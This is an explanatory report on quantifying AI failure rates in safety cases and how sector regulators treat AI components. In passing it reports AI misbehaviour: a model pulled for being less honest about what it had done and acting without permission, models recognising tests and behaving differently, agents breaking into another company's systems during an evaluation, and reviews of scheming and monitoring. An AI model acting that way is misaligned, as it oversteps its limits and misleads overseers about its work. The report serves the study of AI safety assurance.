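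The supplier of the model may also replace it before the operator has finished testing. At one message an hour, it takes about seven weeks of normal work to collect the 299 clean results needed for a limit of one error in 100, and 18 months to collect the 3,000 needed for one in 1,000. The new model may be less safe than the one it replaces. thezvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* quotes a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026 because it was less honest with users about what it had done than its predecessor, and more prone to push ahead with tasks without asking for permission.

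Finally, a model may behave differently when it recognises that it is being tested. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by thezvi, quotes OpenAI documentation that reports more signs of such recognition in GPT-6.2 Astra than in GPT-6 Astra. If a model recognised 90 percent of 30,000 failure-free trials as tests, only the other 3,000 would be good evidence of its behaviour in service. Those 3,000 would support an upper limit on the failure rate of 10⁻³ instead of 10⁻⁴, and only if they were otherwise representative.

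### Measuring the reliability of agents

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor et al., 2026) divides reliability into four properties taken from safety engineering and measures them with 12 metrics. The paper covers 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. The newest include GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. The GPT-6 models were not tested.

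The agents worked on two sets of tasks, GAIA and τ-bench. GAIA has 165 tasks that involve browsing the web, handling files and reasoning in several steps. In τ-bench, an agent deals with simulated airline customers and can issue refunds or change bookings. Other researchers had found errors in 24 of its 50 airline tasks, so Rabanser and colleagues used the remaining 26. They ran each task five times and switched off the models' deliberate randomness where the supplier allowed it.

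| Property | What the tests varied or recorded | Main findings |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Results, sequence of actions and cost over repeated runs | Low consistency of results in all models; similar actions but in a different order |
| Robustness | Tool failures, changed data formats and reworded instructions | Most models coped with the first two; sensitivity to rewording varied widely |
| Predictability | The agent's stated confidence after each task | Average confidence now matches accuracy better, but on GAIA it is no better at separating successes from failures |
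| Safety | Broken rules and their severity, as judged by a language model | Recent models break fewer rules; wrong charges and refunds are the most common violation |

Over 24 months of model releases, accuracy rose substantially, but overall reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones.

The consistency score is (2p − 1)², averaged over all tasks, where p is the share of a task's runs that succeed. A task that succeeds in five out of five runs scores 1, four scores 0.36 and three scores 0.04. Five failures also score 1, which makes sense for a safety case because consistent and inconsistent failures need different remedies. If an agent has an independent 10 percent chance of failing each time it attempts any task, the operator can reduce the failure rate to 2.8 percent by running each task three times and accepting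 the majority answer. If the agent instead always fails on the same tenth of tasks, voting doesn't help, but the operator can identify those tasks and stop assigning them to the agent.

The safety score is harder to use because frequent minor violations and rare severe ones can produce the same score. It equals 1 minus the product of the probability of a violation and the average severity of violations, where each violation has a severity of 0.25, 0.5 or 1. An agent that commits a minor violation (0.25) in one task in 25 scores 0.99, and so does an agent that commits a severe violation (1) in one task in 100. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of their overall average because averaging would hide rare disasters, but the safety score hides them too because it is itself an average over tasks.

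The samples are also far too small to show that an agent meets a strict error limit. Five clean runs of one task are consistent with a failure rate of up to 45 percent at 95 percent confidence. An agent that broke no rules in any of the 26 airline tasks could still break them in up to 11 percent of similar tasks, if repeated runs of the same task always had the same outcome. The study is therefore better suited to comparing agents than to certifying one. Rabanser and colleagues recommend stricter requirements for agents that act without human review. In their view, an agent that succeeds in 90 percent of tasks and fails unpredictably in the rest may be a useful assistant but is unacceptable as an autonomous system.

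### How errors add up over a long task

If each step of an n-step task has an independent probability e of an error that spoils the result, the task fails with probability 1 − (1 − e)ⁿ.

| Error rate per step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9.6% | 63% | Over 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63% |
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% |

An agent that must complete 99 percent of 100-step tasks can therefore make an error in at most one step in 10,000. But the formula can be badly wrong in either direction, as some hypothetical figures show.

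Errors may share a cause. Suppose an agent misunderstands the instructions for one task in 50 and gets half the steps of that task wrong, but makes no other errors. Its average error rate is 1 percent per step, yet only 2 percent of its 100-step tasks fail. If errors at each step were independent, 63 percent would fail.

The formula underestimates the failure rate if developers measure the error rate on separate steps that each start from a correct state. In a long task, the agent works from its own earlier notes and changes, which may be wrong or incomplete. If this raised the average chance of a first error from 0.1 to 0.3 percent per step, the failure rate over 100 steps would rise from 9.5 to 26 percent.

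An agent can also repair some of its errors. If it corrected nine out of ten before they had consequences, a 1 percent error rate would have the effect of a 0.1 percent rate. However, some actions are irreversible, and the misunderstanding that caused an error may also prevent the agent from noticing it.

The operator can avoid these assumptions by counting whole tasks, as it counted whole encounters for the detector, but then a 100-step task gives only one result.

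### Residual risk along a failure path

Even a whole-task failure rate doesn't reveal how much harm the failures cause. Karim, Sitharaman and colleagues (2026), in *From Agent Failure Paths to Quantified Residual Risk*, propose following each failure through the system and calculating a score for the risk that remains. They describe a failure path as a series of steps through seven layers: physical state, sensors, data, computing, actuators, environment and timing. At each layer, information or an action may be corrupted, delayed, missing, repeated or misused through a connection between parts. The score for a path is

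R = F × Rᵢ × E × S × A / K.

F is how often the threat occurs, Rᵢ is how easily it reaches the system, E is how easily it can exploit a weakness, S is the severity of the final outcome, and A is how far the damage spreads. K measures how well the safeguards work. It is the probability of a catastrophe within a set time without the safeguards, divided by the probability with them.

One example is a warehouse robot that has to stop before it hits something. Corrupted sensor data delays its decision, and it then moves unsafely. The probability of a catastrophe within 0.75 seconds is 50.6 percent with the safeguards. Without them it must be about 77 percent, since it is higher by a factor K of 1.527. The example's final score is 2,563,283.

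That score has no unit, and Karim and colleagues advise using it only for comparisons. The software supplies default values for the five factors above the line. K comes from a simulated Markov model, in which the system moves at random between states such as "compromised", "contained" and "catastrophic" at specified rates. This is better than asking an expert to score K out of ten, but the rates still depend on judgment. Running the simulation 5,000 times shows how much the result varies under those assumptions, but doesn't test whether they fit a real robot. The score has no separate term for the planning software's own error rate.

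K also does not show how likely a catastrophe is. Safeguards that reduced the probability from 0.077 percent to 0.0506 percent would have the same K as the robot's, although the danger would be 1,000 times smaller. The other factors would have to account for that difference. The score also includes a penalty for time spent in a degraded state that nobody can observe, multiplied by a weight that the analyst chooses, here 0.35. Under the published formula, this penalty can add at most 0.26 to a score of more than 2.5 million, unless the software rescales it.

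For the site agent, a path can have units throughout. Suppose the agent wrongly opens a closed area once in 100 messages, a simple check misses one such error in 100, and the vehicle drives into the area before anyone corrects the map in one remaining case in 100. At one message an hour, the result is

1 × 10⁻² × 10⁻² × 10⁻² = 10⁻⁶ harmful events per hour,

if every such entry hurts someone. This would just meet the limit, provided that each figure is conditional on the earlier failures in the path. The operator could also remove the path by allowing the agent to close areas but never to open them. A misread message would then cause a detour, and the argument would no longer depend on how often the agent misreads one.

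### An outside review of Google DeepMind's safety case

Developers of general-purpose models have begun to write safety cases for the models themselves. In 2025, Google DeepMind published one arguing that Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm through scheming, or covertly pursuing aims its developers did not intend. According to the safety case, a scheming model would need both the stealth of the most capable humans and situational awareness, an understanding of its own circumstances, and tests indicate that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one.

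For *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026), Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues spent about four person-months reviewing this argument with Assurance 2.0, which Bloomfield had helped to develop. They praise its clear structure and open tests but find that it sets no numerical risk target, and they point out that nobody can determine how much evidence would be enough without one. The case also does not estimate residual risk. DeepMind lists several defeaters of its own argument without estimating the risk from each or explaining why that risk is acceptable.

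A target would have made the required confidence explicit. If a developer accepted at most one chance in 1,000 of severe harm, and nothing limited the harm from a model that could scheme, an assessor would need 99.9 percent confidence that the model could not scheme. The reviewers judge that the tests only weakly support the claim that the model lacks the relevant abilities in deployment. They decline to quantify this support because the evidence overlaps and the probabilities would be highly subjective. A DeepMind estimate of residual risk would have the same weakness, but DeepMind could have set a target without test results.

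Barrett and colleagues also dispute the premise that severe harm requires exceptional stealth. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million computers, although nobody had tried to hide anything. This is a good counterexample to the claim that ordinary oversight stops humans from causing severe harm. Their other main example, a software error that cost the trading firm Knight Capital more than $460 million in 2012, is weaker because the loss is below the $1 billion that the reviewers themselves count as severe.

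DeepMind clarified its main claim before the review and could comment on a draft. As the reviewers understand it, DeepMind deliberately worded the claim broadly because it assumed that oversight would prevent severe harm whether or not the model was scheming. The reviewers could not tell whether DeepMind had used the safety case to decide on deployment or meant it as research. They applied the standard for a deployment decision, which is demanding if the document was only a research example. DeepMind expected the argument to cover immediate successors for four months but did not tie this period to any measurable change in the model.

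### OpenAI's safety cases for training

A model can also do damage before anyone deploys it. During an evaluation in July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, dated 28 September 2026, calls for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding successful attempts at tasks. OpenAI describes full safety cases as an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that matching the rigour of aviation or nuclear power will be difficult, because each new level of capability brings new complexity.

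According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, OpenAI's training guidelines include checks of the training data, stronger isolation of the agents, tamper-proof records and live monitoring that can pause a run. They do not cover deployment. 凤凰网's *OpenAI提出前沿AI训练安全指导原则* (2026) adds that several senior managers should review each case, any of them should be able to veto the run, and a run should stop automatically if nobody acknowledges an urgent alert in time.

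The guidelines are mostly a list of good practices rather than a numerical argument. For example, the guidelines include monitoring with high recall, which detects most misaligned actions. Suppose agents make a million attempts at tasks during training and take a dangerous action in 100 of them. A monitor that detects 99 percent of these actions would still miss one. Whether that is acceptable depends on how much harm a single action could do. The guidelines have a heading on the completeness of residual risk, but thezvi doubts that following the whole list would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system.

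OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) reports that the company has introduced safety cases and requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use and then to customers. The company relies on several layers of protection. These layers help less if they fail together, as with the site vehicle's detector and stopping device, and a more capable model could weaken several of them at once.

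OpenAI also signed agreements with four outside assessors: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi objects that they get less than the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised. Their access is still much better than what DeepMind's reviewers had, because they can receive unreleased versions of models, training data and details of the monitoring systems.

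OpenAI has since proposed that developers demonstrate adequate safeguards whenever a model is about to cross a set capability threshold, as reported in InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). This would give a safety case the measurable expiry point that DeepMind's lacked. The thresholds would be based on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, and other evaluations. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that perplexity is hard to compare between laboratories and does not capture improvements from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. If the other evaluations also failed to capture them, a model could become more capable without triggering a new safety case.

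## What regulators and standards accept in each sector

Few regulators set a maximum failure rate for an AI component. Aviation rules limit how often an aircraft function may fail and leave developers to work out the component's share. Other rules prescribe a development process, restrict what the AI may control, or require the system to do at least as well as a person. Which approach regulators take depends largely on whether the system stays safe after the AI component shuts down.

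### Machinery: combining use and technology

IEC 61508 and the machinery standards based on it offer little guidance on trained models, and some functional safety standards forbid AI altogether. In 2024, ISO and IEC published TR 5469, an advisory technical report. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024) is an identical edition. TR 5469 first assigns a usage level based on how directly the AI can affect a safety function. The table applies these levels to the site vehicle.

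| Usage level | Role of the AI | Example on the site vehicle |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Part of the safety system, and can make decisions automatically | A detector that triggers the brakes |
| A2 | Part of the safety system, but makes no automatic decisions | A model that warns technicians of wear in the laser scanner |
| B1 | Used only in development, for a function that can decide automatically | A tool that writes the braking program |
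| B2 | Used only in development, for a function that makes no automatic decisions | A tool that helps to design a diagnostic display |
| C | Outside the safety function, but can affect it indirectly | A route planner that changes how often the stopping device has to act |
| D | Outside the safety function and unable to affect it | A model on a separate computer that counts deliveries |

The report then assigns the technology to a class. Engineers can develop and review Class I technology with existing safety standards. For Class II, those standards are not enough, but additional methods can establish the properties that safety requires. For Class III, no known methods can establish those properties. One component can contain technology from several classes. The software libraries that run a neural network may be in Class I, while the network itself is more likely to be in Class II or III.

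Existing standards are sufficient for Class I technology at every usage level. Class II technology needs additional requirements suited to its use at levels A1 to C. TR 5469 describes no way for Class III technology to be accepted at those levels. At level D, existing standards are sufficient even for Class III, because technology used at that level cannot interfere with the safety function. Level D is also the only level at which TR 5469 allows a model to keep learning in service.

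The site vehicle's detector belongs in level A1 unless the operator fits a stopping device that fails on at most one demand in 10,000. With a less reliable device, the detector does not qualify for level C, which is for AI whose failure is not critical to keeping the risk acceptable. This is so even if the operator regards the stopping device as the real safety function and the detector as only reducing how often it has to act. Without the detector, the vehicle would rely on the stopping device once per 100 hours, so a device that fails on one demand in 100 would allow 10⁻⁴ harmful events per hour, 100 times the limit.

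TR 5469 sets no error rate for any combination. Developers choose the properties they need from the model's data, training and operation, then select methods and acceptance criteria for each property. An overall argument has to connect these criteria to a general one such as ALARP. It is difficult to decide whether a network belongs in Class II or Class III, because two assessors could disagree about whether the available tests are good enough. The classification would determine whether the operator may use the network at all.

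ISO and IEC are preparing a successor, TS 22440, in three parts. DIN's *Artificial intelligence* describes Part 1 as requirements for use alongside existing functional safety standards. Part 2 will provide guidance, and BSI's *New Work Item Proposal* for it says a joint group of AI and functional safety experts is writing the series. Part 3 will contain examples. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* lists it as a committee draft whose voting and comment period closed on 11 April 2026.

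The EU Machinery Regulation, due to apply from 20 January 2027, requires an outside body to assess safety components whose behaviour evolves through machine learning. Manufacturers may dispute whether this covers a network that stops learning before installation, the only kind TR 5469 allows in a safety function.

### Three standards for automated driving

ISO 21448, published in 2022, divides driving scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether the developers know about them. Developers reduce the risk from known hazardous scenarios by changing the design or restricting its use, and test widely to discover unknown ones. If a detector misses pedestrians in fog, for example, they can improve it, add a radar or keep the car out of fog. The standard requires developers to choose their own acceptance criterion, such as a positive risk balance, and show that the residual risk meets it.

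ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), covers the AI component in more detail. It includes requirements for data, gives examples of architectural measures, and explains how ISO 26262 applies to AI systems. ISO issued it as a publicly available specification, a provisional document that needs less international agreement than a full standard.

UL 4600 requires a safety case for the whole autonomous product. It lists topics the case must address and calls for an independent assessment, but lets the developer set the acceptable level of risk. The third edition, published in 2023, added material on self-driving lorries.

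Under all three documents, a car could use a detector that misses one person in 100 if the developer showed that other parts of the car controlled the resulting risk. A component with an unknown miss rate is harder to justify, because the developer cannot show how much risk the other parts must control. The developer's main choices are then to collect more evidence or restrict the conditions of use.

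### The United Nations rules

On 24 June 2026, a United Nations forum adopted the first international rules for fully driverless systems, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). Manufacturers need an audited safety management system, credible tests and a way to record safety data, and they must monitor the cars after release. They must also show that the system poses no unreasonable risk and drives at least as well as a competent human, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026).

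Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) explains that the rules rely on a safety case instead of a single performance figure. According to GlobalAutoRegs, a site that tracks vehicle regulation, the Japanese co-chair of the group that drafted the rules told the forum that they depend more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring in service than on strict tests with a pass mark. This avoids a pass mark that nobody could verify for rare accidents. But two national authorities could reach different decisions on the same safety case, which a common pass mark would make less likely.

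The forum adopted identical rules under two international agreements. UN News expected them to take effect in about a month, but the secretary of the responsible working party, quoted in CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*, expected January 2027. The British government also expects early 2027.

### Britain's careful and competent driver

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to publish safety principles for deciding whether a car may drive itself. The principles must aim to make these cars at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and to make roads safer overall. The draft principles in the Department for Transport's *Automated vehicles* (2026) set the careful and competent driver as the minimum standard. The department considers that standard higher than the average driver's.

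The draft has ten principles. A self-driving vehicle should:

1. follow traffic law and the Highway Code;
2. stay under control at all times;
3. predict, detect and respond to hazards;
4. adapt to the road and the weather;
5. behave predictably;
6. improve road safety for everyone;
7. interact safely with all road users, especially vulnerable ones;
8. interact safely with the emergency services;
9. drive itself only within the limits of its design;
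10. suit the territory in which it operates.

The sixth principle also rules out a disproportionate increase in risk for any group of road users, so a developer could not offset extra danger to cyclists with greater safety for passengers. The tenth requires statistical comparisons to use human drivers who are unimpaired, attentive and law-abiding, and who drive in comparable places and circumstances. An American average that included drunk drivers would fail this principle because it would count impaired drivers and reflect different driving conditions.

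The department considered a numerical target, such as a set percentage fewer collisions than human drivers, but left it out. It expects British trials to be too small to support statistically significant conclusions in the short to medium term. Police collision records are also incomplete, and a collision target would measure safety only after authorisation.

The first reason is strong, because Britain has only about five road deaths per billion vehicle miles. Showing with 95 percent confidence that a vehicle matches even the average driver would take about 600 million miles without a death, or about 120 years for a trial of 100 cars each driving 50,000 miles a year. The other reasons are weaker, because a target could apply to the annual review of the fleet that the Act already requires. The government could also set a target for minor collisions, which are much more frequent than deaths.

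The draft relies on behaviours that examiners can test rather than on a number. The department reasons that if each vehicle behaves like a careful and competent driver, the fleet as a whole will be as safe as such drivers. But if a car behaves perfectly in 500 independent, representative test scenarios, examiners can conclude with 95 percent confidence only that it would fail in no more than 0.6 percent of such scenarios. They can see whether a car slows down near a school, but not whether it will fail to detect one child in 100,000, so the safety case and monitoring have to cover that risk.

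"Careful and competent" also needs a more precise definition, as the department reports that members of the public found the phrase somewhat ambiguous. The Dutch vehicle authority is considering a clearer benchmark for automated lane keeping, based on a driver good enough to enter training as a driving examiner. This describes the driver more precisely but still doesn't set a failure rate for the car.

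National Law Review gives 9 September 2026 as the closing date for responses. In October, techUK's *Automated Vehicle Safety standards proposed by the government* reported that the department would analyse them and that Parliament must approve the final version. techUK, which represents technology companies, supports using behaviours instead of numerical targets but wants more guidance on how to apply the behaviours.

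### American performance standards

American manufacturers certify their own vehicles against federal performance standards. For example, the standard for automatic emergency brakes, which NHTSA adopted in 2024, requires a car to avoid hitting a test vehicle, and to avoid hitting a pedestrian dummy in both daylight and darkness. The car must also pass tests for needless braking, such as driving over a steel plate without braking hard.

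These tests cover both false negatives and false positives, and anyone with a track can repeat them. But they show only that the car copes with a few prescribed situations. Ten successful runs in one situation show, with 95 percent confidence, only that the failure rate there is at most 26 percent. A developer could also tune the network to the dummy and the steel plate.

No US federal standard yet measures how well a driverless car drives in general. In September 2025, NHTSA announced plans to revise its rules on features such as gear selection, windscreen wipers and lights for cars without human controls. These changes would remove obstacles to new designs but would not test how well the cars perceive the road. The draft United Nations rules could fill part of this gap. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), the American representative said in January 2026 that her government intended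 to publish the draft for public comment. If the United States adopted the rules, a safety case would supplement the usual pass-or-fail tests.

### The audit of Aurora's safety case

American developers have begun to hire outside auditors to check whether their safety cases are credible. Waymo (2025) announced that TÜV SÜD, a German testing company, had audited its safety case programme and its remote assistance. In June 2026, the engineering firm Edge Case announced the results of a three-month audit of Aurora, which operates driverless lorries in the United States.

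Edge Case reviewed the structure of Aurora's entire safety case but only a sample of its claims, which Edge Case chose. It compared them with guidance from NHTSA and with standards including UL 4600 and ISO 26262. It concluded that the case was well structured, substantively in line with good practice and actively maintained. The announcement gives no failure rate, sample size or list of faults.

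Sampling is a reasonable way to look for widespread carelessness. If an auditor checks 100 of a safety case's 1,000 claims at random and 30 of the 1,000 are unsupported, the auditor has about a 96 percent chance of finding at least one. If a single claim is wrong, the chance of finding it is 10 percent, and that claim could be the one about detecting people in the road. The audit is therefore better evidence about how Aurora maintains its safety case than about whether every claim is true. Edge Case overstates this evidence when it describes Aurora's safety claims in general as "backed by hard facts".

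Aurora hired Edge Case as its auditor, and Aurora's chief executive, Chris Urmson, sits on Edge Case's board. Edge Case disclosed this and stated that he does not choose projects or review or influence reports. If this works as described, it rules out direct interference. But Edge Case's managers still answer to a board that includes their client's chief executive, and they may hesitate to publish a damaging finding. A regulator that relied on such an audit would have good reason to require an assessor without this connection.

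Aurora's driverless record is too short to replace the engineering argument. Its lorries had driven nearly 440,000 miles without a driver by the end of June, according to FreightWaves' *Aurora races toward scale with new driverless hardware*. Even with no deaths, that distance would only support an upper limit of about 680 deaths per 100 million miles, more than 600 times the American average for all vehicles. The safety case therefore depends heavily on design. Aurora's *Driverless Safety Report 2025* (2025) has chapters on detecting faults, redundancy and reaching a "minimal risk condition", such as a controlled stop.

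Aurora has also changed the system since the audit began. It launched a second generation of lorries and hardware in July 2026, after completing a safety case for them, and now runs them without the observer who used to ride in the cab. The audit's favourable result does not automatically apply to the new lorries. An auditor would have to check which claims relied on the old hardware or on the observer.

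### Aviation

An AI component in an aircraft must meet the existing failure limits, such as 10⁻⁹ per flight hour for the most critical functions. Testing cannot demonstrate a rate that low, so regulators have focused on how developers build the component and how much authority it has.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) grades AI by its relationship with people. Level 1 assists a person, Level 2 works with a person in a team, and Level 3 acts with more independence. Pai's No Entry sign warning would be Level 1, because the pilots still look for the sign and steer the aircraft. In November 2025, EASA proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI (NPA 2025-07). They cover machine learning at Levels 1 and 2, and EASA plans a further proposal to apply them to particular fields of aviation.

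EASA's approach includes "learning assurance", which extends the usual checks on software development to data and training. Developers must describe the conditions in which the component will operate, show that the data cover them, and verify the trained model. In a 2024 concept paper, EASA also asked for quantified bounds on how well a model performs on new data. A separate, representative test set can provide a useful bound. This requirement is realistic for the runway detector, which may miss one image in ten, but not for a function limited to 10⁻⁹ failures per hour.

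ED-324/ARP6983 is meant to provide the detailed process. EUROCAE, a European aviation standards body, is developing it with the American organisation SAE International, and it was still a draft in 2025. It focuses on models trained before installation. If regulators recognise the standard, developers could use it to demonstrate compliance, much as they now use the guidelines for conventional software. But trust in those guidelines is based partly on decades of experience with software developed under them, and machine learning has no comparable record. For now, AI is easier to justify if it advises a pilot or if a conventional monitor can override it.

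### Nuclear power

Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) limits the reliability that developers can claim for a safety system. In its general principles, ONR advises against claiming that redundant equipment will fail together less than once in 100,000 demands, even for a simple system. It expects a more modest claim, perhaps one in 1,000, for a complex or novel system. The limit reflects what existing data and analysis methods can support, so a developer cannot exceed it merely by multiplying together the failure rates of several neural networks.

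For safety systems that use computers, the UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) expects evidence of high-quality development and a separate, independent examination of the finished system. A carefully trained neural network would still need the independent examination, which is difficult because there is no complete specification to check the network against.

In September 2024, ONR and the American and Canadian nuclear regulators published a joint paper, *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications*. According to the paper, how much care is needed depends on the consequences of an AI failure and on how independently the AI acts. It advises developers to consider how the AI could fail and to design the wider system to limit the consequences, but it sets no error rate. The paper is guidance, so each country's existing rules still apply.

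This allows AI with a high error rate in supporting roles. A model that looks for wear in a pump's vibrations could miss one fault in ten and still be useful, as long as the usual inspections continue. If the operator cancelled those inspections and relied on the model instead, the same miss rate would need a much stronger justification. A network that decided when to shut down the reactor would have to meet the full requirements for a safety system, and a conventional circuit can usually do that job by comparing temperature or pressure with a limit.

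### Medical devices

Medical regulators accept far higher error rates than aviation or nuclear regulators do, because the alternative is often a doctor who also makes many errors. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) weighs a device's benefits against its risks or, for many devices, compares it with a similar one on the market. In 2018, it authorised IDx-DR, software that checks photographs of the retina for diabetic damage and gives a result without a doctor interpreting the images. In the main trial, the software missed about 13 percent of patients with more than mild disease.

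Such a miss rate would be unacceptable for the site vehicle, but the disease usually progresses slowly and patients can be tested again a year later. If misses in successive years were independent, two tests would both miss a patient less than 2 percent of the time. The real figure is probably higher, because an eye that is difficult to assess one year may be difficult the next. The benefit also depends on how many patients would otherwise not have been examined.

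For software that helps doctors find disease in medical images, the FDA requires evidence that doctors perform better with it than without it. This evidence reflects the effects of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on the software, while the software's accuracy alone does not. In draft guidance from January 2025, the FDA also recommends independent test data, confidence intervals and separate results for relevant groups of patients. Separate results would show poor performance for, say, patients with darker skin, even if overall accuracy were 90 percent.

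Medical rules are unusually specific about updates. A manufacturer normally needs new authorisation for a change that could significantly affect safety, but the FDA can approve future changes in advance under a predetermined change control plan. According to the FDA's final guidance on plans for AI, issued in December 2024, a plan should describe the changes, explain how they will be developed and tested, and assess their effects. For example, a manufacturer might be allowed to retrain its software for a new camera, provided the new version passes a stated test. Changes outside the plan still need the usual review.

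If each new version is allowed to be up to 2 percentage points less sensitive than the last, five updates could reduce sensitivity by 10 points without any of them failing the test. Comparing every version with the one the FDA originally authorised prevents this. Similarly, when another manufacturer claims that its device is equivalent to the authorised one, American law requires a comparison with the version from before any changes under the plan.

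### How the possibility of a safe shutdown affects the rules

The table gives the latest status established for each document.

| Sector | Document | Status | Main requirement for a high or unknown failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machinery | ISO/IEC TR 5469 | Published 2024, advisory | Design: separate the AI from safety functions unless additional methods can assure it |
| | ISO/IEC TS 22440 | Part 3 a committee draft; comments closed April 2026 | Process: additional requirements alongside existing standards |
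| Road vehicles | ISO 21448 | Published 2022 | Process, with an acceptance criterion set by the developer |
| | ISO/PAS 8800 | Published 2024 | Process for AI components, including data and architecture |
| | UL 4600 | Third edition, 2023 | Process: a safety case with independent assessment |
| | United Nations rules | Adopted June 2026; expected in force January 2027 | Process, and comparison with a competent and careful driver |
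| | British safety principles | Draft; consultation closed September 2026 | Comparison with a careful and competent driver, judged by behaviour |
| Aviation | EASA NPA 2025-07 | Proposed November 2025 | Process, within numerical limits for the aircraft |
| | ED-324/ARP6983 | Draft in 2025 | Process for developing machine learning |
| Nuclear power | Joint regulators' paper | Published September 2024, advisory | Design: limit the consequences of AI failure |
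| Medical devices | FDA guidance on planned changes | Final, December 2024 | Process: approved limits and tests for updates |

Designers have the most freedom when a machine can stop safely. The rules for building sites can allow a neural network that is often wrong and focus on the stopping device, which engineers know how to assess.

Even within one nuclear plant, the acceptable failure rate for an AI component depends on what it controls. Inserting the control rods stops the chain reaction, but the fuel continues to produce heat, at first about 6 percent of full power. A reactor with a thermal output of 3,000 megawatts would still have to remove about 180 megawatts. Switching off a faulty AI system could therefore be disastrous if it controlled the cooling, though it may be harmless if the system only gave advice.

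Cars can often stop, but not safely in every place, so the AI that finds a suitable place needs assurance too. A simple stopping device therefore can't cover all the risk, which helps explain why road rules combine a safety case with monitoring and comparisons with human drivers.

In an aircraft, the fallback has to keep the aircraft flying. If pilots or a conventional controller can recognise an AI failure in time and do this, the AI can be allowed to fail more often. In medicine, doctors can usually continue without a failed diagnostic aid if they notice the failure and still have the skill and time to do the work themselves. A hospital that replaces its human second reader with AI loses that fallback unless it can bring a second reader back.
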